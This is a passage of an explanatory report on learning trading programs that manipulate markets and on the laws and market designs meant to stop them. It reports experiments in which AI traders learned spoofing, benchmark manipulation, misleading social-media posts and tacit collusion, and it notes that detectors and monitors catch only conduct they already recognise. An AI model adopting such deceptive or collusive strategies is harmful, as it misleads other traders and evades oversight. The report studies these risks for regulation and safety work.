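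An exchange could instead hide the best prices from everyone. Hiding one price level on each side stopped the spoofing in four of the five equilibria that the researchers found in two calmer markets. But in the most volatile market, hiding four levels drove out all the book readers and cut gains by about 5%.

### A program that learned to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether a program would discover spoofing if its reward was its trading profit minus a small cost for each message to the exchange. The simulated market had 1,000 traders who traded on their own estimates of a share's value and ten fast traders who predicted price moves from the balance of buy and sell orders. The learning trader could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the market price, refresh or cancel that order, sell its shares, or do nothing. It trained for ten simulated days, and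 Byrd then measured its profit over ten more.

A restricted version that could only buy, sell or wait earned about $405 a day. The full version earned between about $24,000 and $121,000, depending on the size of its buy orders. To check whether the full version was spoofing, Byrd used a neural network he had trained to recognise spoofing from a sequence of 20 actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network gave the full version an average score of 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a spoofing program that Byrd had written by hand and 0 for a program that did not spoof.

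The program learned the sequence of actions that makes up spoofing, but Byrd had supplied the actions and checked beforehand that a hand-written spoofing program could profit from them. The program therefore had only a few actions to combine, whereas a real trading program might have to search through many more possibilities. The result still isn't trivial, because an honest market maker also needs to place, refresh and cancel orders.

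Byrd's averages per trader also show who lost money to whom. At the most profitable order size, the ten fast traders together lost about $5 million a day. The learning trader gained $121,000 of this, about 2%, and the other 1,000 traders gained the rest. As in Wang and colleagues' market, the spoofer's victims lost far more than the spoofer gained.

Byrd then tried to discourage spoofing in two ways. One version of the program received a smaller reward for a profitable sale if the detector flagged it for spoofing. The other became less likely to choose an action that would make its recent behaviour look like spoofing. The last column of the table leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange, whose results Byrd reported separately.

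| Version | Spoofing score | Daily profit | Average daily loss per fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| All actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| All actions, smaller reward for spoofing | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| All actions, spoofing less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Byrd concluded that the last two versions stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the fast traders' losses make this less certain. Those two versions earned about 50 times as much as the restricted one, and the fast traders lost nearly 50 times as much to them as to the restricted one. The difference may come from honest trading, since the restricted version could not place buy orders below the market price. But the two versions may also have misled the fast traders in a way the detector did not recognise, and Byrd acknowledges that his method can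 discourage only what the detector recognises.

In another simulation, Wang and Wellman (2020) found that a manipulator became less effective when it changed its trading to avoid detection.

### When spoofing is a market maker's best strategy

Byrd's result comes from one program in one simulated market. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas instead worked out mathematically when a market maker's best strategy includes spoofing. Under those conditions, any program that learns the best strategy will spoof.

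At each step, the market maker can place a small or large limit order, trade immediately, or do nothing. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus α*q*², where *q* is the number of shares it holds (negative if it owes shares) and α sets the size of the penalty for the risk of holding them. No single action is spoofing, but placing a large buy order and then a sell order can be.

Spoofing can be profitable because the balance of the order book affects how quickly orders trade. The table shows the researchers' estimates for shares in the technology company Cisco on Nasdaq in April 2023.

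| Order book | Chance that a sell order trades within five seconds | Chance that a buy order trades within five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sellers | 6.7% | 18.5% |
| Balanced | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Mostly buyers | 17.7% | 7.1% |

Suppose a market maker wants to sell some Cisco shares when the order book is balanced. It can offer them straight away, with a 10% chance of a sale in the next five seconds. Or it can first place a large buy order, which makes the book look full of buyers, and then offer the shares with an 18% chance of a sale. But there is also a chance of about 10% that someone fills the buy order first, which would leave the market maker with more shares to sell.

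Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing is the best strategy for some values of α if sell orders are more likely to trade than buy orders when buyers dominate the book, and the reverse is true when sellers dominate. All the Nasdaq stocks they examined met these conditions. A market maker that is less averse to risk spoofs more often, because an unwanted fill matters less to it. A narrower spread makes spoofing less attractive, because each completed trade earns less.

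Sometimes the market maker gains when someone fills its large order, because it can expect to resell the shares quickly. In the researchers' example for Amazon shares, spoofing was worthwhile only when this was true. The US ban on spoofing fits this example poorly, because it requires an intent to cancel the order.

The Nasdaq estimates are weaker evidence than the mathematics because they cover every moment when the order book was unbalanced, and genuine orders probably caused most of those imbalances. A single false order might have a smaller effect. The main model assumes that a large order always tilts the book, but Cartea and colleagues found that their conditions still hold if it does so only some of the time, as long as the effect is meaningful.

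### Learning from 500 practice rounds

A learning trader might need so much practice that it would lose a lot of money before finding a profitable manipulation. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) therefore tests how well one can learn from limited data. Its market has no other traders, only a formula for price impact in which a trade ten times as large moves the price about 1.26 times as far. The market-making robot in Oslo had a similar weakness, because it moved its quotes after every trade, however small.

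A more extreme rule shows why this is exploitable. Suppose every trade, whatever its size, happens at the current price and then moves the price by one cent. A trader who buys one share in each of ten rounds pays an average of 4.5 cents above the starting price and leaves the price ten cents higher. Selling all ten shares at once then earns 5.5 cents a share, before trading costs.

The learning trader trained for 500 rounds of 21 steps each. Its only inputs were its holdings, the time and the price, and it had to finish each round with no shares. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the 21st. The researchers compared it with a conventional method that had a big advantage, because it used the correct formula and only had to estimate the formula's constants from past orders. The table shows the average profit in units of 0.0001.

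| Method | High volatility | Medium volatility | Low volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning trader, 500 rounds | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Conventional method, 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Conventional method, 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |

With the same amount of data, the learning trader did much better than the conventional method at every level of volatility. With only 500 orders, the conventional method's estimates of the constants were often far from the true values, so it made trades that lost a lot of money. With ten times as much data, the conventional method did better when volatility was low.

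But the learning trader's profit was statistically distinguishable from zero only at medium and low volatility. Tsaknaki and colleagues took only the high level from real data, on Microsoft shares, and it was more than five times the medium level. The experiment therefore did not show that the program could manipulate the price profitably at realistic volatility.

The reward is a more serious problem, because it did not measure profit. It rose with the value of the shares the program bought at each step and was reduced by a cost that grew with the size of the trade. The program therefore had a reason to buy early whether or not its purchases moved the price, and the rules forced it to sell at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign of the term that rewarded buying, the program sold first. Its strategy made money in this market, but the experiment is weak evidence that a program seeking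 only profit would have found it.

### Benchmarks and social media posts

Learning traders can also manipulate things outside the order book, such as a benchmark, which is a published figure that determines payments on other contracts. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a learning trader that held contracts tied to a benchmark and could trade in a market whose prices affected it. The trader learned to give up some trading profit to shift the benchmark, and gained more than that on its contracts. This result is less surprising than Byrd's, because the reward directly included a payment for moving the benchmark.

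Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a trading program that learns control over a language model. The learning program chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a sentiment, from extremely negative to extremely positive, for the language model to express in a social media post. A second program read a sample of posts about once a minute, judged whether they were mostly positive or negative, and traded accordingly. The learning program's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and Byrd did not instruct it to mislead anyone.

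Byrd tested the two programs on nine securities, using recorded Nasdaq orders from five days. The learning trader's average profit rose 50%, from about $533 a day without posts to $803 with them, and it earned more in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concluded that it had learned to use its posts to influence the other program's trades.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Profits varied so much between runs that the increase of $270 has a standard error of roughly $200, assuming the runs are independent. The program that read the posts lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, so nearly all of the extra profit must have come from somewhere else. Byrd also measured profits on the same hour of data the learning trader had trained on, and the trader's profits without posts were much lower on new data.

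### Victims that do not adapt

The learning traders in these experiments faced opponents that never learned from their losses. Byrd's fast traders could each lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in a day and still use the same rule the next day. Cartea and colleagues assume that traders respond to the balance of the order book in the same way no matter how often a market maker spoofs them. The program that read social media posts could not detect that some were misleading. Byrd suggests replacing it with a learning program, which could show how much manipulation it takes before readers ignore the posts.

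Wang and colleagues did let victims respond, by allowing traders to stop reading the order book. Many kept reading it, which is the best evidence here that spoofing could survive some adaptation. But their spoofer did not learn, and its false orders could never be filled. None of these experiments tests a program that learns to manipulate against victims that also learn.

Real victims can be slow to adapt too. Timber Hill's robot kept the same weakness for months, and Coscia's method worked for about ten weeks in markets where some of the world's most sophisticated firms were trading. A program that learns to manipulate might therefore profit for a while before its opponents changed their programs.

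Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing in simulated markets was much less profitable, and harmed other traders less, when liquidity was high, meaning there were plenty of orders to trade against. Results from simulated markets with few orders may therefore overstate the danger in heavily traded shares.

A program's training also limits what it can discover. If a firm trains a program only by replaying old orders, those orders won't change when the program posts a false one, so it can't learn that false orders work. It is more likely to learn this in a live market or in a simulation where other traders react.

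### Learning to collude

Learning traders that adapt to one another may learn to cooperate at everyone else's expense. Competition normally limits the profit from a shared opportunity. In Yang and Zhu's model of back-running, for example, ten back-runners together earned less than a third of what one earned alone.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that learning traders can avoid this competition. In their simulations, several programs with private information about an asset's value each learn to maximise their own profit. They learn to trade less than they would if they competed fully, and they earn more, although they don't communicate and nobody tells them to cooperate. Full competition would quickly push the price towards the asset's value, but because the programs trade less, prices reflect less of their information.

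The programs came to collude in two ways. When prices reflected the programs' trading clearly enough, the programs learned to respond to signs of heavy trading by trading heavily themselves, which made it unprofitable for any of them to start. When random trading made prices too noisy for this, the programs tended to abandon aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses and never tried them enough to learn that they were profitable. The second kind of collusion requires no model of the other traders, so it is not exploitation in the sense of using a model of another party's rule.

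Collusion and manipulation can occur together. Cartea and colleagues added a second market-making program that could learn to their model. When the two programs trained together in the same market, they learned to coordinate their spoofing, so that one could benefit from the false impression the other created. When they had trained separately, they sometimes coordinated and sometimes interfered with each other, depending on how many shares each held at the start.

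## Bans, controls, trading halts and changes to market design

Regulators have responded to harmful trading programs by banning some conduct, requiring firms to control their own software, and halting trading when prices move too fast. Some exchanges have also changed how they match orders so that certain kinds of exploitation are no longer profitable. Most of these rules date from when people wrote the trading strategies, and some work much better than others for programs that learn their own.

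### Effects in Europe, intent in the United States

The EU's main ban on manipulation is Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation. The regulation replaced the 2003 directive behind the charges against the Oslo day traders, and its core test is much the same. Article 12 covers any behaviour that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" or holds a price at an artificial level. The text does not make the trader's intent part of these offences.

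Suppose a program posts an order to buy 500 units, sells five units to someone who took that order as genuine, and cancels the large order a fifth of a second later. An American prosecutor using the anti-spoofing provision must prove that the trader intended to cancel the large order when it was placed, while a European regulator must show that the order was likely to mislead. In the European case, as under the older law, the trader can avoid liability only by showing both that there was a legitimate reason for the order and that it followed an approved market practice.

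The difference is smaller for the harshest penalties. A separate EU directive requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime only when it is serious and intentional. In the United States, the general rules against securities fraud require scienter (a guilty state of mind), though courts in civil cases usually accept extreme recklessness.

Article 12 also lists examples aimed at trading programs: orders that overload the order book, orders that make genuine ones harder to identify, and orders meant to "initiate or exacerbate a trend", which comes close to momentum ignition. The ban also covers attempts, according to a consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database. Exchanges and trading firms must report suspicious orders without delay, even if the trader has cancelled them.

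A manipulation test based on effects can catch legitimate trading, as the Norwegian Supreme Court recognised. For example, a market maker that cancels its bids after bad news has left other traders with a false idea of demand. Martins Pereira (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, argues that algorithmic trading has not meaningfully increased the risk of manipulation, and that the provisions on algorithms the EU added to its manipulation ban cast needless suspicion on ordinary trading. She would remove those provisions and keep the general ban.

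It is hard to tell how much manipulation either kind of ban has prevented. Spoofing cases have continued to appear since Michael Coscia's conviction, so the American ban doesn't deter everyone, but nobody knows how many people it has deterred.

There is better evidence for a much simpler measure, which is to withhold data that spoofers can manipulate. The Korea Exchange used to publish the total number of shares that traders wanted to buy and sell, including orders far from the market price. Spoofers could inflate these totals with orders that had almost no chance of trading. Lee, Eom and Park (2013) found that the number of such orders fell drastically after the exchange stopped publishing the totals. The change removed one signal that other traders relied on, and nobody had to prove intent. But spoofers could still place false orders closer to the market price.

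### Controls inside trading firms

In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Some brokers had let customers send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name without checking the orders first. The rule requires a broker to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

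The rule was in force when Knight Capital's faulty program ran in August 2012. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The account ended up with positions more than 3,000 times that limit. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The firm paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. A working limit would probably have prevented most of the loss, so the episode reflects Knight's compliance more than the idea behind the rule.

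European requirements are more detailed. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep their systems resilient, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. A technical standard called RTS 6 spells out what this means:

- Firms must test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before they use it.
- Automatic checks must reject orders that are too large or too far from the market price.
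- Staff must watch trading in real time, and a surveillance system must look for signs of manipulation.
- A kill function must be able to cancel all of the firm's waiting orders at once.

A kill function stops a program from placing more orders, but it does not undo the trades already made. Even with one, Knight would have had large positions to close.

In May 2022, checks like these stopped only part of a mistaken order. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Nordic share prices briefly plunged. The trader had seen a pop-up full of warnings, but the system let him override it.

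European regulators have since paid more attention to the difference between hard blocks, which stop an order, and soft blocks, which a trader can override. New guidance that draws on the lessons of the Nordic crash covers both, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. But hard blocks can also stop large orders that are intentional.

All of these controls are better at catching accidents than exploitation. Coscia's software behaved as he intended, and a check on each order would have passed most of his orders because they were not wrongly priced or absurdly large. Only surveillance that compared his large orders with his small ones was likely to detect the exploitation.

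Martins Pereira argues in a thesis that the EU wrongly assumes simple execution algorithms are less risky and leaves some of them unregulated. The Flash Crash gives this some support, since the program that sold 75,000 futures contracts followed a very simple rule. But the EU definition does cover programs like that one, which choose the timing or size of their orders. It leaves out programs that only choose where to send an order.

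### The American rule that never took effect

In 2015, the CFTC proposed comparable rules for futures trading, called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The rules would have required some trading firms to register, test their algorithms and install controls on their orders. These firms would also have had to keep their source code and let the agency inspect it without a subpoena.

Trading firms objected strongly to the last part, because their code contains their strategies and a leak could ruin them. In 2016 the CFTC offered to require a vote of its commissioners before any such request, but this did not satisfy the critics. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three broad principles instead. These require futures exchanges to have rules that prevent and limit disruptions, to apply risk controls to orders, and to tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

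The change let exchanges decide more of the details. Exchanges know their own systems, but they earn fees from the firms they have to police. The change also left investigators without quick access to code. In Coscia's case, the program's design was some of the best evidence against him. But investigators may find little in the source code of a trading program that learns, because the code describes how the program learns, while its strategy may consist of thousands or millions of numbers produced by training.

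### What regulators expected of AI trading in 2026

By early 2026, the EU had not rewritten its trading rules to cover programs that learn. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published a non-binding briefing for national regulators on how to apply the existing rules. It covers what supervisors should look for, including how a firm accounts for AI in its required annual assessment of its algorithms.

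CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains that a trading firm remains fully responsible when it uses someone else's algorithm. The firm must also test again after any change that might alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk, and its systems must be able to handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

It is unclear how the duty to retest applies to a program that keeps learning. According to Linklaters' separate summary of the briefing, ESMA treats a strategy as a set of decision logic that pursues a defined objective, and expects each strategy to be testable and distinguishable from others. A program may start the month making markets legitimately and learn to layer orders by the end of it, without any change to its code or objective. A firm could freeze the program after training and test each new version, which would fit the rules well but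 lose some of the benefit of learning from live trading.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that existing checks fail here because they are designed for a fixed model that a firm validates once. They propose four layers of continuous oversight: software alongside each model that can block its actions within milliseconds, controls across the whole firm, programs run by regulators to detect patterns across firms, and independent auditors. Their main example is spoofing that emerges among several trading programs. The proposal addresses a real weakness, but the monitors would still have to recognise the conduct, and Byrd's own spoofing detector was limited by the same problem.

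### How price bands and halts work

When controls inside firms fail, an exchange can stop trading. American exchanges began introducing "limit up-limit down" bands for individual shares in April 2013 to prevent a repeat of the Flash Crash. Shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and cheap shares.

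Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $40.00. The lower band is $38.00 and the upper band is $42.00. If the lowest asking price falls to $38.00, the share enters a "limit state". Unless the shares on offer at that price are all bought or cancelled within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share halts trading for five minutes and restarts it with an auction.

A 5% price band around a reference price of $39.98 would have prevented Accenture's shares from trading below $37.98 during the Flash Crash, when some sold for one cent. But the band moves with recent prices, so it limits how fast a share can fall, not how far. A share that fell steadily by 3% every five minutes would stay within its band and still lose about 31% in an hour.

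A separate set of circuit breakers applies when the whole market falls. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

### What happened on stressed days

The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the opening. The exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Many of the funds had fallen far below the value of the shares they held. Arbitrageurs would normally have bought the funds and sold the shares, but it was hard to value or hedge a fund when some of its holdings weren't trading. Some funds reopened at prices that were much too low, rose quickly, hit the upper band and were halted again. The exchanges later changed their reopening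 auctions to allow more time when buyers and sellers were far apart.

The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The market did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. This fits the idea that a pause gives buyers time to return, but the market might have steadied without one. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. The group was not neutral, because it included the exchanges that ran the halts.

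Price bands also work only if they are calculated correctly. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes them let Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, then worth more than $600,000 each, trade at $185.10. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

### Does an approaching halt attract prices?

A trader who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with shares they can't sell. If enough traders do this, they cause the halt. Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in a model how this "magnet effect" could make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

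In January 2016, China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell by 7%. On 7 January, the index reached the second threshold within about two minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. The session included less than half an hour of trading. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four days. Shares were already falling for other reasons, but the small gap between the thresholds gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as they could.

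American evidence is more reassuring. The working group did not find a significant magnet effect in March 2020, when the next threshold was six percentage points away. Brogaard and Roshak studied the price bands on individual shares as exchanges introduced them in stages, and found that extreme price movements became rarer and smaller. A strong magnet effect would have made them more frequent and larger.

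Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found that trading pauses on Nasdaq helped prices to reflect information but were followed by higher volatility and wider spreads. Those drawbacks are a reason not to halt trading for small price movements, when there is less damage to prevent.

Traders can also exploit public thresholds. A trader who would profit from a halt in one market, perhaps through a contract that still trades elsewhere, could try to push the price to the threshold. Some exchanges make this harder by keeping their thresholds secret, as Germany's Xetra has long done, but secrecy also makes it harder for honest traders to plan.

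In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to study whether AI agents would require further safeguards, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*. The options included circuit breakers and a kill switch that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. This research, also covered in Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026), had not produced a rule.

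### Races to hit stale quotes

Trading halts don't stop exploitation that is small and constant. One example is latency arbitrage, the race to trade on out-of-date quotes. If the price of an index future jumps in Chicago, quotes for related funds and shares elsewhere are briefly out of date. Everyone can see the jump, but the exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever arrives first gets the whole profit.

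Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race between traders, because an order that arrives too late leaves no mark on the order book. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade and to cancel. The roughly 2.2 billion messages covered the shares of the 350 largest British companies. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same quote at almost the same time and at least one succeeded and one failed.

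The table gives their main results. The first five rows cover the 100 largest companies or the races, and the last three are cost estimates.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common gap between winner and first loser | 5–10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |
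| Cost to other trading | 0.53 basis points |
| Annual value of races in Britain | About £60 million |
| Annual value in share markets worldwide | About $5 billion |

The gaps between winners and losers were so short that in about 4% of races the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, and won only because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. The six leading firms took about 80% of the quotes hit in races but had posted only 42% of them, so much of the profit came from others who had posted quotes.

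Market makers recover such losses by quoting wider spreads. Investors in the sample paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points. The races cost the equivalent of about 17% of that spread, and Aquilina and colleagues conclude that trading would be cheaper by the same proportion without them. A large fund would notice this saving, though an ordinary saver barely would.

The British figures are reliable because they come from complete records, but they depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. With a window of up to three milliseconds, races made up 44% of volume. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange. The researchers' estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

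### Batch auctions

Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim had already proposed a remedy, the frequent batch auction, which resembles batch settlement on Ethereum. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.01 when news raises their value to £10.10. In a continuous market, the fastest trader buys them and makes £90. In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel the offer. A trader who is ten millionths of a second faster benefits from that lead only if the news arrives in the last ten millionths of a second before the auction, which happens about one time in 10,000.

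Even if the market maker fails to cancel, fast traders can make little profit. Several of them want the same 1,000 shares, and being first no longer helps, so they have to outbid each other. This raises the price to about £10.10, and the market maker sells at the correct price. Spending millions on a faster connection therefore no longer makes sense.

One objection to these auctions is that if only one exchange holds them, investors who want to trade immediately may go elsewhere, and the races will continue there. Exchanges would also lose income, because they sell fast connections and data, which auctions would make less valuable. A spoofer could still place a false order early in the period before an auction and cancel it just before the end, unless the exchange hid the orders or banned late cancellations. Holding an auction every tenth of a second also would not stop other traders from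 noticing that a pension fund has been buying all afternoon.

Real-world evidence on batch trading is scarce. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until 23 March 2020, when it moved to continuous trading. The change came during the pandemic crash, so a simple comparison of costs before and after is unreliable. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe runs auctions of up to a tenth of a second alongside continuous markets. Some large investors use these auctions, but auction prices stay within the range quoted elsewhere, so the results can't show what would happen if a whole market switched. The 17% saving therefore remains an estimate from theory and data on races, and nobody has demonstrated it in a real market.

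### Speed bumps

A speed bump delays some messages but keeps trading continuous. The best-known is at the US exchange IEX, which delays orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. This delay is at least 35 times the usual winning margin in races between traders in London.

IEX's delay protects orders that customers have pegged to the current market price. IEX's computers receive prices from other exchanges without the delay, so they can update the pegged orders before a faster trader's order gets through. The delay does not directly help a market maker cancel an ordinary quote in time, because it applies equally to everyone's orders. In 2020 the SEC also approved an IEX order type that moves to a less exposed price when the exchange's formula predicts that the market is about to change. Exchanges rarely use such predictions to protect people from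 fast traders. Citadel Securities challenged the SEC's approval in court and lost in 2022.

An asymmetric speed bump delays only orders that would take someone else's quote. The market maker can cancel its quote during the delay, which removes most of the profit from sniping. But if a pension fund buys on several exchanges at once, a market maker may also see the first purchases and withdraw its quote while the fund's order is still waiting. This makes the displayed price less reliable for the investors the rule is supposed to help.

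Canada's Alpha exchange introduced such a delay in 2015, varying randomly between one and three milliseconds. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found that it helped fast market makers on Alpha avoid unfavourable trades, while conditions worsened on other exchanges. Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, studying the same change, found no evidence that it affected trading costs across the whole market. Neither study found a large benefit for investors, though Alpha also changed its fees at the time, which makes the delay's effect harder to isolate.

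In February 2020, the SEC rejected a similar plan from Cboe's EDGA exchange to delay incoming orders by four milliseconds. The SEC was not persuaded that the delay was targeted narrowly enough at latency arbitrage to avoid treating other traders unfairly.

### Whose intent counts when a program learns to manipulate?

A change to market design that makes it unprofitable to trade against stale quotes works whatever the trader intended. Bans, however, often depend on intent. Byrd's learning trader came very close to spoofing although nobody had told it to. If a firm's program did this in a real futures market, American prosecutors would have to find someone who intended to cancel the orders before they were filled.

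The programmer may have intended only to make money, and the executive who approved the program may not have known what it would do. The program chooses to cancel the orders, but the law does not treat software as a person who can intend things or go to prison. Barr and co-authors examine this gap in *Reinforcement Learning, Algorithms, and Manipulation Law*, drawing on the simulated trader that learned to move a benchmark.

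Joe Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, makes the same point in a series of articles. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, he writes that the law on manipulation is "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". Another article in the series, which Davis Polk also summarises, says that the legal system depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without a human telling them to. Hall asks what could replace scienter if something similar happened in a securities market.

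The legal gap is narrower than it first appears. A firm that let a program place large orders, checked that spoofing would be profitable and then trained the program on profit alone would have trouble claiming that the spoofing surprised it. So would a firm that saw its large orders almost never trade while its small ones often did, and left the program running. In a civil fraud case, either firm's conduct might amount to recklessness. The anti-spoofing provision is harder to apply because it requires an intent to cancel. Convicting anyone would be hardest when a program has been manipulating for only a few days and nobody has noticed.

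Europe's effect-based test deals with this more easily. If a program's orders are likely to mislead, a regulator can act against the firm without deciding what anyone intended. Article 12 also covers "any other behaviour which manipulates the calculation of a benchmark", and that clause does not mention knowledge. This could matter for a program like the one in the benchmark experiment. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), a version of that study, found that the manipulator's gain is likely to come at the expense of people on the other side of contracts tied to the benchmark. Those people need not have traded with the program.

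But liability without intent may punish a careful firm for behaviour it could not have foreseen, and firms might respond by abandoning useful programs. Article 12 also covers individuals who took part in the decision to carry out the activity. When the trader is a learning program, it is unclear whether that means the person who chose its reward, the person who switched it on, or nobody. The conduct is also hard to detect. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* raises the idea of "market manipulation bounty hunters" as one way to make punishment more credible.

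Neither approach handles collusion well. The learning traders in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations sent no false orders, and they never made an agreement, which competition law generally requires to find a violation.

Hall wants Congress to act soon instead of leaving the answers to individual enforcement cases, as happened with cryptocurrencies. In remarks quoted by Davis Polk (2026), he thinks the question should become which system produced an outcome and "who is responsible for putting that system into the market". Breeden has likewise said that a human must be responsible for each model. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published that November, sets out what the British regulator expects of firms that develop or deploy agentic AI products.

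If whoever deploys a program is responsible for what it does, the standard for adequate testing matters a great deal. Replaying old market data can show that a program places large orders and cancels them, but not whether those orders would mislead anyone. A simulation in which traders respond to its orders would be more informative, if those traders resembled real ones closely enough for the program to behave as it would in the real market.

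## What carries over to AI agents that model one another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans how to do a task, acts through software tools, looks at the result and repeats. Companies already use such agents to negotiate contracts with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). As more buyers and sellers do the same, agents will increasingly deal with other agents. Some researchers fear that these agents will then exploit one another as trading programs have. Put step by step, the argument is:

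1. AI agents act on models of one another.
2. Others can exploit an agent that responds predictably.
3. Whoever does so keeps the profit, while part of the cost falls on other people.
4. Agents react to one another so quickly that the damage can grow before anyone stops it.

### What supports each premise

Trading programs model one another crudely, often using only the balance of the order book. Language models can do so in much more detail. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents given a summary of the other side's priorities took them into account accurately and early in their reasoning. It cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that leading language models build sophisticated models of their opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors.

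An AI agent may also be easier to study than a trading program. The Oslo day traders had to learn the market maker's rule by trading against it with their own money. Thousands of people may use agents built on the same language model, and anyone can rent that model and practise on it in private. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such test runs could build trust by letting one agent check how another is likely to behave. The same tests would also help someone looking for a weakness. They would be only a rough guide, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the instructions from the agent's owner are private.

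When trading algorithms race to hit stale quotes, spreads widen even for investors who take no part in the race. AI agents that exploit one another could easily harm third parties too. If a restaurant's agent falsely tells customers' agents that a rival has a hygiene problem, the rival loses business even though it never dealt with the agent that lied.

The Flash Crash is the main evidence that speed compounds damage, and it is good evidence. But we can learn little from it about exploitation, because nobody seems to have set out to exploit the large selling program that helped trigger the crash.

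### From flash crashes to "high-frequency negotiation"

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, draw the comparison with trading most directly. They expect that once most people have an AI assistant, the assistants will bargain faster and more often to get their users the best deals. They call this "high-frequency negotiation" and think it could become as important to society as high-frequency trading is now. They also fear that wealthy people will buy better agents, win better deals and become even wealthier.

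Hammond and colleagues worry about agents built on the same few models. If many respond to the same signal in the same way, they may all try to buy or sell at once. Agents that also adapt to one another could, in theory, behave chaotically, so that a tiny change at the start leads to a completely different outcome. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of this among the most advanced AI systems.

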